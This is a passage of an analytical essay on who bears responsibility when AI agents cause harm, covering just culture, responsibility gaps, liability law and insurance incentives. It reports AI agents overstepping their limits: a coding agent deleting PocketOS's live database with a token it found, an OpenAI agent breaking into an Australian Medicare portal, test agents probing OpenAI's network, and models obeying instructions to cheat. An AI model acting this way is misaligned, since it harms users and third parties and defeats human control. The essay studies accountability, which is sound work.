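Kirwan expects that controllers who fear blame will avoid the assistant or agree with it whenever a situation is unclear. They may also leave out of a report that they considered its advice and preferred their own experience, because this could count against them in court. The organization would then lose the information it needs to improve the assistant. These are predictions by three experts working through a safety culture questionnaire, so they need testing with controllers who use such systems.

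There is better evidence that people will blame the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants, who imagined a mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans. Nothing in the scenario indicated which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human.

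An operator's willingness to accept blame is therefore weak evidence of fault. Investigators should be especially careful when a company calls someone the "human in the loop", a phrase that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) associates with shifting liability to users and contractors. The paper also notes that explanations of Chernobyl placed much of the blame on the plant's operators.

### Approving a restart or stopping a test

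On the public record, the leaders who restarted OpenAI's test on July 7 look more mistaken than reckless. They had a list of repairs and apparently did not know about the message board. The European aviation standard requires serious disregard of an obvious risk, which would be hard to show without knowing what the leaders asked and what their staff told them.

The on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 knew about the board, but OpenAI seems to have had no clear rule on when to stop. It now has a rule that responders pause by default for the most severe alerts. A responder who knowingly ignored that rule would commit a violation, even if letting the test continue in June was an honest mistake.

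The company also has to protect people who stop a test unnecessarily. Pausing tens of thousands of agents over a false alarm could waste days of work. If managers hold this against the responder, the next responder will look for reasons to dismiss an alert. After a false alarm, reviewers should find out what was wrong with the alert and judge the responder only on whether he or she followed the procedure.

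### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had done so more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It has not published specifics, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and it did not link the dismissals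 to METR or the breach.

The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his view that the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

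Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received access for recruiting and asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not act. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, because her inbox did not separate the two accounts, and told the executive within minutes.

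If that account is complete, Wang made a slip that a latent condition had provoked and reported it promptly, which is exactly what just culture is meant to protect. The case is different if OpenAI has evidence that she opened such emails deliberately or repeatedly. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, nor can they assess what Korbak and Balesni shared.

The letter also says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the breach investigation, whereas OpenAI calls them clear. A dated copy of the policies would help settle this. An independent reviewer could compare it with the employees' messages without publishing anything confidential. Such a review would also address Dekker's objection to letting an interested party decide what conduct is acceptable, since the employer here wrote the policies, judged the conduct and chose the penalty.

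Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up. The three say this is already happening, though they are not neutral. An employee who sees colleagues leave after working with outside investigators, and does not learn what they did wrong, has reason to avoid such work. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

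The law offers limited help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees are not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A responder who warned an outsider on June 27 that agents were probing OpenAI's own network would have been describing a danger that was not necessarily a crime. California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

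## Who answers for what an agent did

An employer that forgives an honest mistake must still answer to the people the mistake harmed. If the furniture company's agent deletes the live database, 40,000 customers will want an explanation, and some will want compensation. The agent can't give them either. Some philosophers think there may also be no person it would be fair to blame.

### The responsibility gap

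*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what to expect, so an operator who follows it takes on responsibility for the results. Matthias holds a person responsible for burning down their house while using a candle properly, but he holds the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

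Sometimes he would hold nobody responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, he would have society bear the loss.

Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. He imagines an elevator that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own settings. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs his company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will eventually be short, but it could not have predicted this one, because the elevator had changed its settings since leaving the factory. The elevator also learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

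His argument applies less directly to most AI agents. A model does most of its learning before release and then stays the same until the developer changes it. The furniture company could learn from replays how often its agent deletes the wrong database, but not when it will happen. But agents also pick up information as they work. Tests of single agents would not have shown OpenAI what 1,200 of them would do with a message board.

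In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it addresses much of what a victim wants to know. A company can be answerable for deploying a machine even if it did not foresee what the machine would do.

The law already treats employers this way. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the employer usually has to pay because the driver was doing its work, even if it chose the driver well and could not have predicted the crash. The same reasoning would make the furniture company answer to its customers for what its agent did. Matthias misses this partly because he discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together.

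Payment doesn't settle everything, however. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to others, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI.
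- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because private contractors now do the work.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

Culpability gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organizations have long produced them because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them controls the outcome. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

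Requiring companies to pay would compensate victims and give managers a reason to be careful, but it would not explain why an accident happened. OpenAI could pay Hugging Face for every hour spent on the July breach, and the public still would not know why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules are enough "legal solutionism." They also warn that people who find no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

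### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it often takes the blame, despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft also lost its automatic protection against stalling, which happens when the nose is too high for the wings to provide enough lift. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the other couldn't feel this through his own controls. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the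 stall warning stopped. The warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets concentrated on the crew. Airbus already knew that the aircraft's type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

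Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage people to blame the pilot. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicized accident, when people have seen little of the evidence.

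### The Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

In November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that nearly always works. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

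The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that showed what operators were doing.

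In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The Air France pilots had four minutes to make sense of confusing warnings, whereas she could have looked up and braked. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish operators who don't check readily available evidence from those who know of contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway. They think failing to check resembles negligence, and Vasquez did not check the road. It is therefore reasonable to hold her partly responsible,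 but charging no one else is harder to defend, given what the NTSB found about Uber's managers.

Companies that use AI agents are creating similar jobs. Suppose the furniture company's operator has to approve 300 of the agent's commands a day alongside other work, and nearly all of them are harmless. One day the operator approves the deletion of the live database. The log will show that the operator approved it, but an investigator should also ask who decided that one person could check 300 commands a day.

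Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the human more when a human and a machine both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

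In the loan-processing experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, where nobody could tell who had made the mistake, participants held the human more responsible if the teammate was an AI. These participants all judged short invented stories, and more evidence might have changed their minds. But the public often has little more than a brief account in the days after a real accident.

### PocketOS: four companies and nine seconds

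No operator approved the deletion that affected PocketOS in April 2026, so the argument was about which companies were responsible. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On April 24, it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a test environment.

The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed a token, which is a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume, which the agent deleted in nine seconds, contained the live database and its backups.

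On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. The latest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken the rules it was given. He published this as a confession, but it needs checking against the log, like any explanation an agent gives afterwards.

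Crane accused Cursor and Railway and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. His own company also had some control over what happened.

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Its choice of agent, where it kept its tokens, and its own backups | Keep the token out of the agent's reach, and keep a recent backup elsewhere |
| Anysphere, which makes Cursor | The agent's standing instructions and the approvals it needed | Block deletions until a person approves them |
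| Anthropic, which developed the model | The model's training | Train the model to ask before deleting anything, and not to use logins it happens to find |
| Railway, the hosting provider | What each token allowed, and how deletions and backups worked | Delay deletions, and make limited tokens the obvious choice |

Railway replied within days. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the data from its separate disaster backups. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a volume through its website, but not when a program sent the command directly. It then extended the delay to direct commands.

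The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the job required. Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular actions, which the types Abdelwahab describes don't offer. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live database, but it wouldn't have worked if PocketOS needed to manage the web addresses of its live service. A token limited to managing web addresses would have protected the database and worked for either environment.

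Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. With that phrase he attributed the agent to PocketOS, although he also acknowledged the missing delay. Crane later praised Cooper for restoring the data within 30 minutes of learning of the problem.

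Anysphere and Anthropic had said nothing publicly when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared. Without their accounts, outsiders cannot tell why Cursor's safeguards did not stop the command or how often the model issues commands like it.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. According to Crane, PocketOS made no such decision but left a powerful token where the agent could find it. This is a latent condition, much like the furniture company's broad permission.

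The case has two of the features described in *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026): no single company controlled every link in the chain, and the agent acted faster than a person could have stepped in. But the paper also argues that people's decisions about permissions, training and deployment lie behind any such deletion. Each company in the table could have done something to prevent this one. We can therefore say what each company should fix, even though the problem of many hands makes it hard to say who deserves the most blame.

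The rental firms could still turn to PocketOS. They were its customers, and it had to help them whatever it thought of its suppliers. Whether PocketOS could recover its losses from those suppliers was a separate question, and Crane said he had consulted lawyers about it.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had no supplier or customer to blame when an agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, because it had developed the model and was running the agent itself. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

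The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time, or June 18 in the United States. OpenAI found it while reviewing past training and tests after the Hugging Face breach, and had recorded it internally by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. It told the government about four weeks later, on September 10, in an email to an address where members of the public report security problems.

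It waited, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), because it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. It now says it should have shared its early findings sooner.

The government was slow too. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The portal's weakness also contributed. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not "particularly high", though he stressed that nobody had asked it to climb.

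OpenAI's staff knew what had happened for four weeks before the email and chose to wait. OpenAI might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular break-in, but that argument would not apply to the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to Australian lawmakers on October 6 that the company had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The hearing helped close the public accountability gap because elected representatives could question a named executive.

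Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A conviction might be difficult because, under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorized access to data requires someone to intend the access and know it is unauthorized. A prosecutor can establish a company's intent by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but an employee, agent or officer must have committed the act. "Agent" here has the older legal meaning of someone authorized to act for another, and a court might not extend it to software.

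A legal duty to report breaches promptly would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to prove what the agent or the company intended in June. Lawmakers would need to set the penalties carefully, because a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has less reason to search its own records, which is how OpenAI found this breach.

### What courts have decided

Civil courts can hold a company liable without deciding what its software intended. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrote that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. This contradicted a page on the airline's website, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given.

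British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, writing that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at the airline had foreseen the wrong answer.

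The decision is well known, but its reach is limited. The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow its decisions. It also found the airline careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. The case concerned false information given to a customer, whereas Hugging Face had no dealings with the agents that attacked it.

In a later ruling, from July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue a claim that Workday's software for screening job applicants had discriminated against him. The judge held that Workday could be liable as the legal agent of the employers that used the software, if they had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. The ruling relies on employment law, so it would not directly help PocketOS sue Anysphere or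 Anthropic, but it shows that a supplier, and not only its customers, can sometimes be liable for what its software does.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as a company like Matthias's elevator manufacturer might, or that others share the fault.

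The European Union dropped a planned directive on AI liability, but its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People harmed by a defective product will not need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive protects individuals rather than companies, and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to claim for a deleted customer database. It would have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers or prove that one of them was at fault.

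## How assigning cause affects the decision to deploy agents

Rules about who pays also affect what companies do before anything goes wrong. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise the agent closely or use it less. If it expects the agent or a junior operator to be blamed instead, it has less reason to do either, and letting the agent work alone will look cheaper than it is.

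### How carefully and how much

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the decision about how carefully to do a risky activity from the decision about how much of it to do. Drivers, for example, choose both how carefully to drive and how many miles. Under a negligence rule, they pay for an accident only if they were careless. Careful drivers still have some accidents but pay nothing for them, so they will go for a drive on a whim even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the harm they can expect to do.

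A company that uses agents takes care by testing them, limiting their permissions and keeping a working backup. It also chooses how many tasks to give them. If investigators ask only whether someone was careless, their investigation works like a negligence rule. They may find that an operator approved the wrong command, but never ask why the company gave its agents 10,000 tasks a month instead of 1,000.

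Customers who know the risk can restrain a company by paying less or going elsewhere. But Shavell showed that under a negligence rule, customers who underestimate the risk buy too much. Published findings therefore matter even when no one pays compensation. Customers who read that an outage was "user error" may conclude that the agent is safer than it is.

If strict liability always lets victims who take reasonable care recover their losses, those victims have no reason to do less of whatever exposes them to harm. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on each side's care and the harm done gives both sides the right incentives.

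### What an approval step is worth

Suppose the furniture company pays $60,000 a year for someone to approve its agent's riskier commands. Dropping this step would add a 2% yearly chance of a $4 million loss, an expected cost of $80,000 a year. The approval step is worth keeping, but whether the company keeps it depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Its expected cost from dropping approval | Its saving | What it does |
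|---|---|---|---|
| All | $80,000 | $60,000 | Keeps approval |
| Three quarters | $60,000 | $60,000 | Could do either |
| Half | $40,000 | $60,000 | Drops approval |

If half the loss falls on others, the company gains 20,000 dollars a year by dropping approval, while customers and strangers lose 40,000.

A company that blames the agent still bears some of the loss. The furniture company would lose four days of orders whomever it blamed. Blame affects the costs that depend on other people's judgement, such as compensation, fines and lost customers.

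Assigning cause may matter more inside the company. The manager who drops approval saves the department 60,000 dollars a year and has about an 82% chance of going ten years without the accident. If the accident happens, the whole company bears the loss, and a report that names the agent or the operator as the cause leaves the manager's decision unexamined.

Requiring a person's approval isn't always worthwhile, because an operator who has to approve 300 commands a day may catch very little. If dropping approval added only a 0.5% chance of the loss, the expected cost would be 20,000 dollars, and the company would be right to do so.

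### How blame hides the risk

Even a company that bears the whole loss has to know that the risk is 2% a year. It can't learn this from its own accidents, since it would have one every 50 years on average, so it has to rely on near misses.

Suppose the operator stops two dangerous commands a year, and one in 100 such commands would have caused the 4 million dollar loss. If the company punishes operators for letting the agent get that far, the operator may report only one of the two. The company then estimates the yearly risk at 1% and the expected yearly cost at 40,000 dollars, and stops requiring the operator's approval. It would make the same mistake if just over a quarter of such reports were missing, because its estimate of the risk would fall below 1.5%.

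Two small errors can also combine. A company that bears 90% of the loss and hears about 80% of the near misses will estimate its expected cost at 57,600 dollars, just below the saving.

Protecting operators who report near misses addresses this problem, but companies can also hide what they know. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and suppress an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability might reduce this temptation, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding its carelessness.

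### Experiments on delegated cheating

The argument so far assumes that people behave worse when they can leave the objectionable part to a machine. The best experimental evidence concerns cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In most of them, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

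In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. The more vaguely participants could instruct the machine, the less honest they were.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Told it what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
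| A machine trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who set the dial could profit from a lie without stating one. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because honesty also fell among participants who had to state the lie as an explicit rule, which the researchers had not expected.

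In a second experiment with 801 participants, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated whatever the method, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when they could give vague instructions. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as before. In Shavell's terms, the chance to be vague changed how people used the machine but not how often they used it. This is evidence against the idea that people hand over more work to avoid responsibility for it.

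The researchers also had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask the AI for it more often. Human and AI agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Across this die game and a similar game about paying tax, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four AI models obeyed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. An explicit ban on cheating at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most.

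These results are only indirect evidence about companies. Participants risked a few cents, worked alone and faced no investigation, so the experiments did not test the effect of blame. A company has auditors, but it also has more money at stake and more people to share the responsibility. The models tested are old, and Ozer and Nti found that newer ones vary widely.

The participants also wanted the dishonest result, whereas no manager at the furniture company wants to lose the database. A closer parallel would be a manager who sets a demanding target for an agent and avoids asking how the agent will meet it. Köbis and colleagues recommend against systems that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Investigators can apply this by recording who set the agent's goal and what they could have expected it to do.

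### What insurers charge for

An insurer could make a company account for the risk before an accident happens and someone assigns blame. If dropping approval raised the furniture company's premium by 80,000 dollars, the company would keep approval even if its managers didn't know about the risk.

Trout and colleagues propose premiums of roughly this kind. Insurers would ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people oversee it. They would also measure how much the company uses its agents, much as some car insurers track driving, so the premium would depend on Shavell's second decision, how much to use them. Insurers already reward precautions in other fields. Premiums for nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

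Several of the report's authors work for insurers or brokers, which would gain from a larger market. The report acknowledges that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance has made companies more secure.

Few insurers price agents this way yet. As of March 2026, according to the report, over 90% of insurers' exposure to losses from agents was in policies that do not mention AI. A company with such a policy may pay the same premium whether or not a person approves its agent's commands. If the policy covers the whole loss, removing the approval step costs the company nothing until the insurer raises the premium. The company may therefore have too little financial reason to keep that step, even when investigators assign the cause correctly.

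Insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to other people. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the broadest one excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, and he expects disputes over how far such wording reaches.

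More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). A filing doesn't show that an insurer has added the exclusion to its customers' policies. If it has, a customer bears more of the loss, and a customer that has read the change has more reason to keep approval. Erin Kenneally says in an interview, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), that many companies have lost cover for AI without buying a replacement. Her company sells evidence that insurers use to price AI risk, so she has a financial interest in the problem.

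Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most of their policies cover a loss only if there was a security event, such as unauthorized access. But an agent can do serious damage with access that the company gave it, and some insurers may not treat it as a security event when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision.

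Insurers could also exclude faults in the underlying model from coverage. Trout and colleagues favour this for now, because three developers supply over 80% of the market and one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. They admit that without good logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in how the customer set it up.

Each kind of policy gives the company a reason to prefer a different explanation of the same accident.

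| Policy | What the insurer asks | Explanation that favours the company |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, with AI excluded | Did the harm arise out of generative AI? | A person made a mistake |
| Cyber | Was there a security event? | The agent used access it was not supposed to have |
| AI policy that excludes faults in the model | Was the model or the setup at fault? | The company set the agent up badly |

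Suppose the furniture company's agent writes assembly instructions that leave out a bolt, an employee publishes them unread, and a chair collapses under a customer. Under the first policy, the company would want to blame the employee, and the insurer would want to blame the agent. Because both contributed, the claim would depend on how a court interpreted "arising out of", even after a complete investigation.

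*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) discusses the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent used a valid token that PocketOS had created for another purpose. A cyber insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether that was unauthorized access.

### Which explanation suits whom

Developers and deployers have a stake in how people explain an accident. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in several of the incidents AI companies and testers disclosed in the summer of 2026, a model exploited an unintended opening, such as internet access or a configuration error. One can truthfully say either that the model should not have used the opening or that someone should not have left it there.

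A developer that sells the model will usually prefer to blame an accident on "customer misconfiguration" rather than a "misaligned model." Blaming misconfiguration protects the product and suggests that other customers are safe if they choose the right settings. If the developer blames the model instead, its managers may be excused, but customers will have reason to fear that the next agent could do the same.

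OpenAI risked few sales by calling its models misaligned after the Hugging Face breach, because nearly all the agents involved ran on a research model it never planned to sell. Anthropic's harsh criticism of Claude Mythos 5 is more credible because it reflects badly on a model it sells. But Anthropic had newer models that behaved better in tests, so the criticism also gave customers a reason to upgrade.

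A deployer that bought its agent from another company gains more by blaming the model than one that built its own, because this excuses its managers and may support a claim against the supplier. Blaming the model helps less if management has publicly committed to agents, since people will then ask why it relied on them so heavily.

Amazon had an interest in the Kiro dispute as both the tool's developer and its deployer. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it sold Kiro by subscription, and its leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. Blaming Kiro would have hurt sales and made that goal harder to reach, while blaming "user error" did neither. These interests are a reason to check Amazon's explanation, but they don't prove it was wrong.

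### Has any company changed its use of agents?

No published evidence shows that a company changed how much it used agents because of how it or others explained an incident. The closest case is Amazon, where the evidence is mixed.

Amazon blamed the user for the Kiro disruption but still made peer review mandatory. Before that, its AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions without peer review (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). So a company can blame a person and still restrict its agents. It's unclear whether Amazon would have restricted them further if it had blamed Kiro.

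In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors, the Financial Times reported (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The newspaper saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026).

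Amazon says that only one of the outages it reviewed involved an AI tool. An engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon updated its guidance. A company that blames AI-assisted changes for an outage has a reason to slow them down, but if it blames an old wiki page, it can correct the page and continue as before.

It is unclear which remedy Amazon chose. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a senior vice president wrote that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but that Amazon denied having such a rule. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact and concludes that Amazon put people back in control. Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset", according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset'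 after outages*. Amazon has not published how many AI-assisted changes its engineers made before and after the outages, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of this affected their use of AI.

In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. This suggests that perceived risk affects deployment, but it doesn't show whether the explanation of an incident changes how risky leaders think AI is.

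Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving managers the same account of an accident, varying only whether the stated cause is the agent, the operator or the decision to stop requiring approval. They would then ask each manager whether to keep a $60,000 approval step. To learn what companies actually do, researchers would need to know what share of agents' actions required a person's approval before and after real incidents. Insurers that track their customers' use of agents could eventually supply that data.
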